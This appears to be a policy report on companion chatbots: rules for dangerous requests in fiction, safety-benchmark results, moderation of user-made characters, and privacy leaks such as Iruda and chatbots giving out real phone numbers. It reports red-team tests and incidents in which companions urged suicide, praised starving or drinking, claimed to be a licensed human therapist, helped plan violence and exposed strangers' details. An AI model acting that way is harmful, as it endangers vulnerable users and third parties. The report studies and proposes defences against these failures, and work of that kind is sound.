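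The companion should also ask how the user is when they return, and could send the follow-up message that the Jed Foundation recommends. Both will be difficult with children in California from July 2027, because Adam's Law turns off memory between conversations by default and restricts push notifications. Those defaults are reasonable limits on a product that profits from attention, but a parent who wants the follow-up will have to change the settings before a crisis.

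## Setting rules on instructions for dangerous activities

A user who shows no sign of distress can still ask a companion chatbot for something dangerous. These requests usually involve weapons, violence towards other people, drugs, extreme dieting, stopping a prescribed medicine without a doctor, or methods of self-harm. In California, SB 243's protocol covers only suicide and self-harm, and the wider protections in Adam's Law apply only to children. For adults, operators mostly have to write their own rules on everything else.

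A rule that covers only "instructions" would miss much of the harm a companion chatbot can do, because encouragement can also be dangerous. With weapons, the danger lies mainly in technical information that the user would struggle to put together alone. Stopping medication takes almost no explanation, so the harm comes from a trusted companion calling it a good idea. With extreme dieting, a companion can do harm both by supplying a target and by praising the user for sticking to it.

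### Four tests and the trouble with fiction

An operator can sort requests by how severe the possible harm is, how usable the requested detail is, what the user says they intend, and how old the user is. All four tests work reasonably well on a plain question to a general assistant, but less well when the request is part of a story.

An operator that sets rules by severity can ban some information outright, such as how to build a weapon that could kill many people, and leave room for judgement on lesser dangers. Because stories often depict terrible acts, the operator should rate a reply by what someone could do with it, not by how dark the plot is. A quiet domestic scene might contain something a reader could copy even when a battle with ten thousand dead does not.

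Detail is usable if a reader could act on it in real life. This includes quantities, materials, the order of steps and the names of real suppliers. Fiction rarely needs such detail, although some writers value accuracy, and a character's dialogue can contain instructions as precise as those in a manual. A story that runs for weeks can also build up more detail than any single message contains, so a check on detail has to cover the earlier conversation.

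Intent is harder to set rules for. A user who says they want to hurt a colleague gives the operator a strong reason to refuse even vague help. In role-play, though, the user may be speaking as a character, and the operator cannot verify a claim that a question is research for a novel. A sensible rule would be stricter when a user states a wish to cause harm, but would not allow detail that would be dangerous in anyone's hands just because the user gives a harmless explanation.

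In role-play, "I'm fifteen" may describe the user or the character. A verified account age is a better guide. If a user on an adult account steps out of the story to mention a maths test tomorrow, it is safer to assume that the user is a child.

### One crime scene under two rules

An operator can ban a theme, such as murder, or allow the theme but ban details that someone could use in real life. Suppose a user and a companion are writing a crime story. The user plays a detective trying to prove that a nurse, played by the companion, killed her brother over an inheritance.

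| What the user asks for | Ban on the theme | Ban on usable detail |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse's thoughts after the death | Refuse | Write it |
| The detective catching her in a lie | Refuse | Write it |
| Exactly what she used, how much, and where she got it | Refuse | Keep it vague |
| Whether the user's own brother deserves the same | Refuse | No rule applies |

The main advantage of the theme ban is that crude software can enforce it. However, it also blocks most crime fiction, and it adds very little safety in the first two rows, where nobody could learn anything dangerous. The detail ban leaves the story intact. In the third row, the nurse can say that she will take the answer to her grave, which fits her character as a murderer and means the operator doesn't have to interrupt with a lecture.

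The last row shows a case that the ban on details doesn't cover. The user is no longer talking about the story, and the companion could do real damage by agreeing with them, even if it gives no usable facts. The operator needs a separate rule that the companion must never encourage real harm, even in vague terms.

The case for banning themes is stronger when the user is the person in danger. In Dupré's *After Teen’s Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots*, the suicide researcher Kelly Green warns that the more time a person spends thinking about suicide, the more they reinforce those thoughts. Role-play that casts the user as a suicidal character reinforces them even when it contains no usable detail. An operator could ban that kind of role-play and still let users discuss a novel in which someone dies by suicide.

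### What the companies' terms prohibit

Character.AI's terms have barred the promotion or glorification of self-harm and suicide since at least October 2023, according to Dupré. Futurism reported that they also bar content "promoting terrorism or violent extremism" and "excessively violent" content, which leaves moderators to judge what is excessive. These clauses restrict how content treats a theme, so they might not cover a calm, factual explanation of something dangerous, even if a reader could act on it.

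In 2025, eSafety found that Nomi's and Chub AI's terms had the bigger gaps on self-harm. Character.AI had the clearest prohibitions of the three companies but still hosted many of the characters described below.

### Nomi's objection to censorship

The most direct objection to such rules came from Nomi's maker, Glimpse AI, in early 2025. *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (Guo, 2025) describes the incident that prompted it. Al Nowatzki, a podcaster who deliberately pushes chatbots into absurd situations, had spent months in a role-play with a Nomi companion. By January 2025, the companion's character had died in the story. When Nowatzki, who was never at risk, said he wanted to join her, the chatbot encouraged him to kill himself and gave explicit instructions.

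He asked the company for a hard stop whenever suicide came up, or at least a crisis number in each reply. A support worker answered that Nomi did not want "any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts". The company later told Guo that word blocks and blind refusals "have severe consequences of their own". It preferred to teach the model to listen to and care about the user, and added that malicious users could still get around the model's "prosocial instincts".

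Nowatzki's second experiment makes it less convincing to blame malicious users. In February he created a new companion, left it on the default settings, and talked to it about despair. Within six prompts it was recommending methods of suicide. He had also switched on a feature that lets companions write first, and the next day he found two messages urging him to kill himself. An input filter cannot catch messages like these, because the user has written nothing for it to check. Any rule on dangerous content therefore has to cover messages a companion sends unprompted.

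Other reports went beyond self-harm. The OECD's April 2025 incident summary, *AI Chatbot Nomi Sparks Harmful Incitement* (2025), records reports that Nomi had also provided graphic instructions for sexual violence and terrorism.

Glimpse AI was right to object to word blocks, because a companion that goes silent at the word "suicide" fails the person who most needs to talk. That is a reason not to ban the topic, but an operator can still forbid the instructions and encouragement that Nowatzki received. Meetali Jain, a lawyer in the Garcia case, told Guo that what the company called censorship was just guardrails. The word also suggests that the companion has opinions to suppress, when the company had chosen the model and its training.

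Nomi has since partly moved away from this position by adding the permanent instruction and model checks described earlier. These measures cover only self-harm, so they do not address the reports about violence.

### How often companions give harmful answers

Nowatzki's conversations show what can happen but not how often. Juneja and Lomidze (2026) measured the frequency for Replika in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. They wrote nine personas with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder, or the outlook of an "incel", a member of an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. A language model played each persona on a paid Replika account set to boyfriend or girlfriend mode. After small talk, the persona raised a series of risky subjects.

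A second model then labelled 1,674 pairs, each made up of a message and Replika's reply. Juneja and Lomidze report that 15.2% of the replies were harmful, though their breakdown by persona adds up to 14.2%. Both figures appear to include the small talk. For the risky scenarios alone, the rate works out at about 18% and varies greatly by subject.

| Scenario | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Compensating for eating | 62.5% |
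| Substance use after trauma | 56.2% |
| Withdrawal from other people | 46.9% |
| Violent fantasy | 31.2% |
| Self-harm as a way of coping | 6.2% |
| Passive suicidal ideation | 6.2% |
| Active suicidal ideation | 0.0% |

Replika did far better on suicide and self-harm than on food or alcohol, plausibly because its developer had worked hardest on the subject that attracts lawsuits and legislation. If so, it matters a great deal which subjects the operator's policy lists, because safe behaviour on suicide did not carry over to eating disorders.

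Few of the harmful replies that Juneja and Lomidze quote would count as instructions. When one persona announced a plan to restrict food, Replika promised to support it "no matter what". When another described drinking every night to cope with flashbacks, Replika offered to "help you keep this going". After a persona stated an intention to do something risky, 71.8% of Replika's supportive or mirroring replies were harmful. Replies that redirected the user or set a boundary were seldom harmful, but they made up less than 5% of the total.

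The exact percentages are uncertain. The 31.2% for violent fantasy is about 5 replies out of 16. The labelling model agreed with human annotators on 86.8% of a sample of 250 pairs, but if about 15% of the sample was harmful, a program that labelled every reply harmless would have agreed with them on about 85%. The gap between 62.5% and zero is probably too wide for labelling errors to explain. When Juneja and Lomidze ran the same personas on Character.AI, 35.7% of 1,586 replies were harmful.

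Misplaced support is also hard for software to catch. *AICompanionBench* (Ren and Ebrahimi, 2026) tested 20 language models as judges of 2,123 real Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. The models could be effective at detecting explicit harm but were limited at detecting implicit harm. An output filter built on such a model would probably block dangerous instructions more reliably than warm support for a bad plan.

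*Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025) is the largest study comparing platforms. The researchers put 5,000 harmful questions to 16 services, including Character.AI and Chub AI. On each service, they divided the questions among 100 of the most popular characters, then did the same with another 100 characters. An automated judge rated 65.1% of the answers unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten general models. Unsafe rates ranged from just under 39% to 80% across the services and were below 25% for every general model.

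The 65.1% figure also covers questions about fraud, defamation, misinformation and other matters, so it is not the rate for dangerous instructions alone. In the category of illegal activities, which includes detailed plans for crimes, the typical service gave unsafe answers about 80% of the time. Each question was asked in a new chat without a fictional scenario, so the answers are hard to excuse as fiction.

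Training for role-play may explain part of the gap. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) reports that after a small Llama 3 model was trained to play characters, its role-play score rose from 21.5 to 27.6, while its average score on three safety benchmarks fell from 95.1 to 83.3. An operator that adapts a safe model to play characters should therefore test its safety again, even if the original developer's results were excellent.

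Campaign groups have run smaller tests with accounts presented as children's. For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adult researchers posing as five fictional children aged 12 to 15 spent 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI characters. They logged 669 harmful replies, including 98 that involved violence or harm to the user or others and 58 that involved mental health risks. A Star Wars character told a researcher posing as a 13-year-old girl how to hide from her parents that she had stopped taking her antidepressants.

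The count of 669 mixes themes with usable advice. It includes both a pirate character's proposal of robbery and the advice about antidepressants, although only the latter could be followed outside the story. ParentsTogether Action also does not give the total number of replies, and its researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves, so the count cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary users would get such replies. The test took place before Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat, but it does show that the filters of the time let some very bad advice through to accounts registered to children.

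In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), another campaign group, published a test, run with CNN, of whether chatbots would help users plan violence. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots, including Character.AI and Replika. The accounts were in the United States and Ireland (Better Internet for Kids, 2026). The researchers' prompts reflected real kinds of attack, such as school shootings and assassinations, and hinted at the supposed attacker's motive.

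Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. The eight included both companion chatbots, and the exceptions were Claude and Snapchat's My AI. Only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of its responses. Character.AI's characters helped with questions about targets and weapons 83.3% of the time.

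Futurism called Character.AI the worst of the ten, although Perplexity (100%) and Meta AI (97%) helped in a larger share of responses. Character.AI stood out because its characters encouraged violence in seven cases, including one against a politician the user disliked. A general assistant that answers a question about a building may have failed to detect the hints of violence, but a character that urges an attack is plainly responding to the violence itself. Gizmodo fairly criticised the test's limited scope and statistical rigour, but a rate of 83.3% is still far higher than an operator could defend.

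Some of this may have improved. In October 2026 an unredacted lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had encouraged self-harm and extreme dieting in conversations from 2025. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour after the company added safety measures, but one reporter can try only a tiny fraction of the service's characters.

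### Reviewing characters that users make

Character.AI hosts more than 10 million user-made characters, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). At one minute per character, the 16 moderators the company reported in 2025 would need about five years of full-time work to review them all. Human review of every character before publication is therefore unrealistic, and software has to do most of it. When ParentsTogether Action's researchers published their own character in 2025, it went live immediately with no sign of a safety review.

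Some harmful characters should be easy to catch. In December 2024 Futurism found dozens of popular Character.AI characters modelled on real mass killers, many with the killers' full names and photographs. The company removed the ones the reporters had listed, but in March 2026 a simple keyword search found more, including 24 from a single account. Blocking a list of killers' names would have stopped most of these characters.

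Removing characters one at a time, after a journalist complains, also leaves their creators free to make more. In *Character Flaws*, López G., Siegel and McAweeney (2025) investigated the communities that build characters such as school shooters and "anorexia coaches". When an operator removes such a character, it should also check the creator's other characters and search the catalogue for close copies.

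Characters with helpful descriptions are harder to judge. In late 2024 Dupré found dozens of Character.AI characters devoted to suicide, some romanticising it and others claiming expertise in preventing it. One of the supposed helpers, with 1.5 million chats, opened by placing the user in a suicidal scene. When Dupré asked another for a helpline, it replied, "You have me, why do you need other humans". In 16 conversations with characters that offered mental health support, the company's crisis pop-up appeared three times. All the characters were still online when Dupré's article came out.

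A ban on promoting suicide would not cover a character whose description promises to prevent suicide. But the opening message is fixed text, so the operator could have used software to flag the suicidal scene before anyone saw it. To check how each new character replies after that message, the operator can send it a few test messages.

"Therapist" characters raise a similar problem without mentioning suicide. They remained popular, and the Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) tested five of the most-used ones. In ParentsTogether Action's test, an "Autism Therapist" told a 13-year-old that it was a real person with years of training. It also praised her plan to lie to her parents and visit the apartment of an adult man she had met online.

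A companion character can be unsafe even when it acts like a therapist. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) simulated users in crisis and counted the warning signs in each chatbot's replies. The companions tested were Replika and Character.AI's Bully, Friend and Therapist characters. For each companion, more than 76% of conversations contained at least five warning signs, compared with 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. The general assistant Grok 4.3 recognised the crisis in 85.0% of its conversations, but 82.5% of its conversations still contained at least five warning signs.

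An operator could reasonably ban characters from claiming to be human or to hold a professional licence, and move any conversation with a "therapist" character to its best-tested model. Banning therapist characters altogether would be simpler, but users would probably recreate them under another name, such as "good listener".

Software can also help reviewers choose which characters to check. Wei and colleagues trained a program to identify less safe characters from features such as occupation, personality and relationship to the user. Villains and criminals were among the least safe, and they gave advice on real fraud and other crimes. The program scored 0.81 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. With that many errors, it is better suited to choosing characters for human review than to deleting them automatically.

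Popular characters were less safe than others on 13 of the 16 services, and the difference was statistically significant on 8 of these. An operator that adopts stricter rules might therefore lose some of its most successful characters. The finding also suggests starting with a review of the few hundred most popular characters, which would cover a large share of conversations at little cost.

### The cost of refusing too much

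Wei and colleagues' comparison used only harmful questions, so a chatbot that refused everything would have scored perfectly, though it would have been useless for fiction. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a world of inoffensive characters would lack depth, and they do not call for an end to all unsafe conversations. Character.AI's co-founder Noam Shazeer went much further in a 2023 interview that Dupré quotes, calling the chatbots "just entertainment" and asking what standard people apply to a comic book.

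The comparison with comics supports allowing dark themes but not usable detail or encouragement, because a chatbot, unlike a comic book, can answer questions about a user's own brother. Adults who want to write about murder, addiction or war lose very little under a rule that allows these themes but bans usable instructions.

Over-refusal does more damage in harm reduction, which means making a risky activity less dangerous for people who will do it anyway. A user who plans to take a drug at a party may ask which warning signs mean a friend needs an ambulance. A filter that bans all discussion of drugs would block this question, even though the answer could save a life. A companion chatbot can answer it, urge the user not to be alone, and point to a local drug service, while declining to suggest doses or explain how to get a stronger effect.

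The same approach works for medication and food. Someone who has already stopped taking a medicine needs to hear that stopping suddenly can be dangerous and that a pharmacist or doctor can advise them today. Someone who is hungry and ashamed after a week of dieting needs a kind reply that does not praise the diet or set a new target. If the companion refuses to discuss either subject, the user may well turn to a forum where strangers will encourage them to continue.

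Stricter limits on themes are reasonable for children, because a 13-year-old loses less than an adult when a companion declines to write a violent scene, and has less experience judging bad advice from a favourite character. These limits should not block questions about safety, since a child whose friend has collapsed at a party needs the same answer as an adult.

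## Keeping the chatbot from giving out phone numbers, email addresses and other personal details

A phone number in a chatbot's reply can harm someone who has never used the chatbot. The number may belong to a user's former partner, a person whose private messages were in the training data, or a stranger whose number the model happened to produce. SB 243 has no rule on this, so the main constraints on operators are general privacy law and their own rules.

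### Six routes into a reply

An operator needs to know which routes its product leaves open, because a control that works on one may do nothing about the others.

| Route | Example in a companion chat | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised training data | The model repeats an email address from a web page in its training data | Remove details and duplicates before training, or train with differential privacy |
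| Web search | A user asks where an ex lives, and the product looks it up | Refuse to look up private people |
| Training on users' chats | A character repeats an address that another user once typed | Keep chats out of training, or remove the details first |
| Memory shared between accounts | A companion greets one user with another user's news | Separate memory for each user |
| Characters based on real people | A user puts a classmate's number in a character's description | Check descriptions before publication |
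| Invented numbers | A character makes up a phone number for itself, and the number belongs to a stranger | Check replies for numbers |

A chatbot's reply rarely shows where a personal detail came from. If a character gives out a working mobile number, the model may have memorised it, found it online or made it up. If staff misidentify the source, their fix will address the wrong problem.

### Memorised training data

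A language model learns by predicting the next piece of its training text. It mostly picks up general patterns, but it also memorises some passages word for word. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked out 1,800 samples that looked copied, and confirmed that 604 of them were. Of those, 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals.

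Models are much more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models reproduced a passage that appeared ten times about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. Removing duplicates is therefore an easy and effective first step. However, deduplication software looks for repeated passages, so if one phone number appears on fifty pages with different text around it, all fifty copies may survive.

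Before training, a developer can also use software to find and remove phone numbers, email addresses and names from the data. The software misses details that identify a person through context alone, such as a reference to the only dentist in a small village. It also removes the phone numbers of hospitals and crisis lines, though that matters little if the operator uses ordinary code, rather than the model, to display them.

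An operator that uses another company's model can ask the developer what personal data it removed from the training data, but the operator cannot clean that data after the model is trained. No one can reliably remove one person's phone number from a trained model. The sure remedy is to retrain the model without the number, which is too expensive to do for each complaint.

### Differential privacy

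Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record in the training data can change the result. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two sets of training data that are identical except for one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

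For example, S could be the set of models that tend to give out Ana's phone number. Under the formula, adding Ana's record can raise the chance of getting such a model to at most e^ε times the chance without her record, plus a small allowance, δ, which developers set close to zero. If ε and δ were both 0, the record would make no difference. The same limit applies to anything the finished model writes.

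Suppose a model trained without Ana's record would still produce her number by luck in one reply in a billion. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so training on the record could raise the chance to at most about 7 in a billion (ignoring δ). With ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the chance could rise to about 3 in a million. Both training procedures count as differentially private, so an operator that advertises the term without giving ε reveals little about how strong the protection is.

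Developers can limit how much a model memorizes from any single example, including personal details, by training it with differential privacy. Training adjusts the model in many small steps, each calculated from a batch of examples. Differentially private training caps how much any one example can affect a step, then adds enough random noise to mask that effect. The noise also obscures some of what the model should learn. Google's VaultGemma, a small model released in 2025, has an ε of at most 2 (a lower ε means stronger privacy), and Google rated it about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. A companion company that competes on lively conversation would find that loss of usefulness hard to accept.

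The definition also protects one record at a time, and the developer decides what counts as a record. If Ana's number appears in ten records, the multiplier can grow to e^(10ε), which for ε = 2 is about 485 million, too large to protect her. Removing duplicates first strengthens the guarantee. For chat data, a record should be everything one user has written, since a person may mention the same address in hundreds of messages. Even this may not protect the user's sister if several relatives have typed her number.

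### Iruda

The best-documented privacy failure by a companion chatbot involved Iruda, which the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched on 23 December 2020. Iruda had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*.

Scatter Lab also ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, that analysed people's private chats on KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging service. Science of Love users submitted their conversations and paid to learn how much affection the messages showed. In January 2021 some of them noticed that Iruda was mentioning real names and detailed addresses, as Bu reported in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues (Comprehensive)*. A few said that when they gave Iruda a former partner's pet name, it answered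 in a tone like the partner's. Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* reports that phone numbers also appeared in conversations.

Iruda gave out personal details partly because of how it produced replies. Scatter Lab had trained a model on KakaoTalk messages, but the model selected each reply from a database of about 100 million messages that women in their twenties had sent, rather than composing new sentences. Iruda could therefore send a stranger someone's address without the model having memorised it. Differential privacy in training would not have prevented this, because Iruda used the stored messages as its replies.

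That left the filter that cleaned the database as the only safeguard. Even a good filter would miss many personal details in a database this large. If 1% of the 100 million messages had contained a personal detail and the filter had caught 99% of those, 10,000 would have remained that Iruda could send.

Scatter Lab first said that it had deleted names, phone numbers and addresses from the data, along with all digits and English text. It later conceded that its algorithms had missed some real names, depending on the context, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. But South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the company had trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. The company may have been describing the reply database, and the commission the training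 data, but the users' reports suggest that the filter did not work well on the reply database either.

The same weakness appeared in a sample that Scatter Lab posted in October 2019, more than a year before Iruda's launch, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company admitted that its automatic removal of names had missed some, Cho reports in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*. The commission counted 22 first names and 34 locations in 1,431 messages, along with information about people's gender and relationships.

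Scatter Lab argued that users had consented because the terms of its two apps mentioned "new service development". The commission rejected this because users could not have guessed from those words that a chatbot would send their messages to strangers. Each KakaoTalk chat also included at least one other person, who had usually not consented at all.

Scatter Lab closed Iruda on 12 January 2021, the day the commission opened its investigation, according to MLex's *South Korean AI developer shuts down chatbot following privacy violation probe*. Three days later the company decided to discard the reply database and the model, according to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. This was the right remedy, because no filter added afterwards could have guaranteed that the model retained nothing from the 9.4 billion messages. However, the company kept the original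 chats unless a user asked it to delete them.

On 28 April the commission found eight violations and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900), or about 15 US cents for each person whose messages the company used. According to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, the violations included collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent and keeping former users' data.

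A court ruling has since made such a case potentially much more expensive. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for a group of users, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. Scatter Lab argued that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the data, by replacing or removing whatever identified people directly, and that the training was scientific research, which does not need consent. The court rejected both arguments. It awarded each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won (roughly $73 to $290), and the company appealed, according to Wooyoung Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. If all 600,000 users had won the minimum, Scatter Lab would have owed 60 billion won, more than 500 times the regulator's penalty.

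Iruda returned on 27 October 2022 with a different design. Seungjin Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that a generative model now wrote each sentence, that the company blocked human-written sentences from being sent, and that it had pseudonymised the personal details in its training data. The chatbot can therefore no longer expose personal details by sending a stored message directly. But a generative model can memorise its training data, so the result still depends on how well the company cleaned that data this time.

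Scatter Lab checked a random sample of the new version's replies and rated 99.56% of them safe. At that rate, 4,400 replies in every million would be unsafe. The figure covers insults and sexual remarks as well as personal details, so it doesn't show how often the chatbot gives out personal details. By Scatter Lab's count, about 2 million people have used the chatbot.

eSafety found that companion companies still commonly train models on users' chats. The classifiers they run on those chats to find self-harm material would not flag an ordinary message containing a home address.

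### Memory and real people's characters

To keep one user's memories out of another's chat, the operator labels each stored note with the user's account and fetches only the notes labeled with the current user's account. Ordinary code has to enforce this before the model receives any text. Instructing the model in the system prompt not to mention other users would be a poor substitute, because a model given another person's notes may repeat them.

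Staff can test whether a companion keeps each account's data separate by telling it an invented phone number in one test account and then checking whether it gives out that number in others. This test will not detect disclosures between people who share an account. On a shared family tablet, for example, the companion may reveal one user's conversation to their spouse.

User-made characters need a separate check. If a creator puts a classmate's phone number in a character's description, the model can give it to anyone who chats with that character. Operators can search descriptions and opening messages for contact details before publication with almost no effort. They have little reason to allow exceptions, since a fictional character doesn't need a working phone number.

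A character can also expose someone without revealing contact details. In October 2024 an American father discovered a Character.AI character with the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter, who had been murdered 18 years earlier. The company removed it for breaking its rule against impersonation. A pattern search would not have flagged the profile, and neither would a list of famous names. Software that compares uploaded photographs with pictures online might have caught it, but for most private people the operator will depend on a complaint from someone who knows them.

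### The 2026 phone-number cases

In May 2026 Eileen Guo, who had earlier reported on Nomi, published an article in MIT Technology Review on chatbots that give out people's real phone numbers. According to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026), the article covered ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find personal information about individuals.

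A reporter who wrote about Guo's article got their own address and phone number from ChatGPT, though both were out of date. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) points out that American cities used to deliver a book of such details to every home, and nobody thought it strange. The comparison is only partly fair, because a phone book covered one city and could not help a caller work out which of three women with the same name had recently left her husband. An outdated answer can also do harm, because somebody else probably lives at the old address.

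*El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no…* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes the clearest case of a chatbot giving out a wrong number, which happened to Fernando, a 39-year-old engineer in Spain. In August a stranger wrote to him on WhatsApp to demand a refund from an online pharmacy. She then apologised and sent a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash gave his number as the pharmacy's. Other people asked him about a used mountain bike, a delivery of mangoes and where to take a car for cleaning. By October he had received at least eight such messages or calls. In most of the cases he could trace, the number came from Gemini Flash, but ChatGPT had given it to a Russian cook looking for work at a restaurant.

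Google suggested that the model might have hallucinated the number, meaning that it produced a plausible but false answer. Pure chance cannot explain eight contacts, though, so something made this number more likely to come up than others. If chatbots had invented 10 million Spanish mobile numbers, spread evenly over 100 million possibilities, the chance of at least one number coming up eight or more times would be about 1 in 45,000.

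Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) gives two possible explanations. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks the number may have appeared on business pages that ended up in the AI companies' data. Fernando, the engineer, has had the line only since 2021 and suspects that a company used it before him. José Hernández-Orallo, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, thinks the models may have generated the number without having it in their data, because language models are more likely to produce some combinations of digits than others.

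Petrini's account more easily explains why two companies' models gave the same number. An ordinary web search for the number found nothing, which is weak evidence against her account, but a page can disappear after a developer has copied it. Cleaning the training data would help only if she is right, but blocking the number in the chatbot's replies would work either way.

The mistake also exposed the people who contacted Fernando. One woman sent him a question about a gynaecological laser treatment, with her name and photograph attached. Messages misdirected by a companion chatbot could be far more intimate. A user in love with a character may well ask for its number, and the model may invent one as part of the story. A stranger would then receive the user's declaration of love or plea for help.

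### Checking replies for phone numbers

An output filter can catch a personal detail wherever the chatbot got it. The filter usually works by pattern matching, which means it searches for text formatted like a phone number or an email address. Email addresses are easy to detect because they contain an @ sign. Phone numbers are harder because their formats vary by country and an order number can look the same, and home addresses are harder still.

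A filter that matches text patterns can detect a phone number but not identify its owner. Suppose 2,000 of a chatbot's replies each contain a phone number, and 100 of those numbers belong to private people. Removing every number would protect those 100 people, but it would also remove 1,900 harmless numbers. Some of these could be for crisis lines, and removing them could endanger users.

The obvious improvement is a list of numbers the chatbot may always give. If 1,200 of the harmless numbers are known crisis lines and other public numbers, exempting them leaves 800 to judge, of which 100 are private. The operator could remove all 800 or add a second check, such as name recognition software, which labels the words in a text that refer to people. Suppose the software finds a person's name beside 80 of the 100 private numbers and 150 of the remaining 700 harmless ones.

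| Rule | Private numbers removed | Private numbers missed | Harmless numbers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every number | 100 | 0 | 1,900 |
| Exempt the 1,200 known numbers and remove the rest | 100 | 0 | 700 |
| Exempt the known numbers and remove the rest only beside a person's name | 80 | 20 | 150 |

The last rule relies on software that looks for people's names, so it would have missed Fernando's number, which appeared beside the name of a pharmacy. Such software also works badly in fiction, where nearly all the names belong to characters, and it misses nicknames and names that are also ordinary words.

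For a companion, the middle rule is probably best. It blocks 700 harmless numbers per million replies, but people seldom use a romance app to look up businesses. The filter can replace the number with a suggestion to check the business's own website and leave the rest of the reply unchanged. Blocking harmless numbers would be a bigger problem for a general assistant, because its users often ask for business numbers, so its maker might check each number against the business's website before sending it.

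Two further exemptions would reduce needless blocking. The chatbot could repeat a number the user typed earlier in the same conversation, because the user already knows it. A character in a story could also give out a number from 555-0100 to 555-0199, because North American phone companies set that range aside for fiction.

The list of permitted numbers should also be kept up to date, because crisis lines sometimes change their numbers and a phone company may give an old one to a new customer. The filter should compare whole numbers, since a model that gets one digit of a crisis line wrong sends a person in danger to a stranger. Adding the crisis referral as fixed text after the model has finished its reply avoids wrong digits.

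Blocking people by name is less precise, because it affects everyone who shares the name, including characters in a story. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", a name many people share. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

### Refusing to look people up

The model's memorised data no longer matters much when a companion can search the web, because the search may return a person's address from a page published yesterday. The operator can strip contact details from the pages before the model receives them, using the same patterns as the output filter, and can train the model to decline requests for them.

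OpenAI's Model Spec takes the second approach. The company's models are not supposed to provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. They may give a public official's office phone number but not a personal one. This is a sensible standard because it depends more on what a stranger could do with the detail than on whether someone has already published it. A rule that protected only unpublished details would have allowed almost everything in the Gizmodo reporter's case.

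Refusal works best on a plain request for a named person's address. It works less well when the user asks for harmless facts one at a time, such as where a woman works, which gym is nearby and when its evening classes end. The output filter does not block these answers because none contains a phone number, but a former partner could use them together to work out where to wait for her. The check has to cover the whole conversation to detect this, as a check for suicide risk does.

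A companion chatbot has more reason than an assistant to be strict, because the user's conversations with it often show why they are asking. If someone has spent three evenings grieving over an ex and then asks for her new address, the chatbot should not help find her. It can refuse kindly and keep talking with the user about the grief. It can still help users find a dentist or a public office, or suggest asking a mutual friend to pass on a message, so that the other person can decide whether to respond.

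### What companies' rules need to cover

This problem differs between companion products depending on what they share. Character.AI and Chai publish characters that other users can open, so they need rules on what a creator may write about a real person. Character.AI's ban on impersonation suits the character based on the murdered daughter, but it suits less well an openly fictional character whose description contains a real neighbour's address. A separate ban on private information would cover both cases.

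Nomi has no sharing feature, so a companion modelled on a real person stays with the user who made it. This limits how far the person's details can spread, but it doesn't stop a user from acting out an obsession with a colleague. Pi has no user-made characters, so its operator mainly has to review the model, its memory and any search tool. Scatter Lab's first rules on Iruda show the danger of writing only for the company's benefit. Users could learn from the clause on new services what the company might do, but not what would happen to their messages.

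No product's terms of service can stop the model from inventing a phone number, and in the Spanish case nobody had broken the terms. The operator therefore needs a corresponding rule for its own system, such as "the chatbot never gives a phone number that is not on the approved list or already in the conversation".

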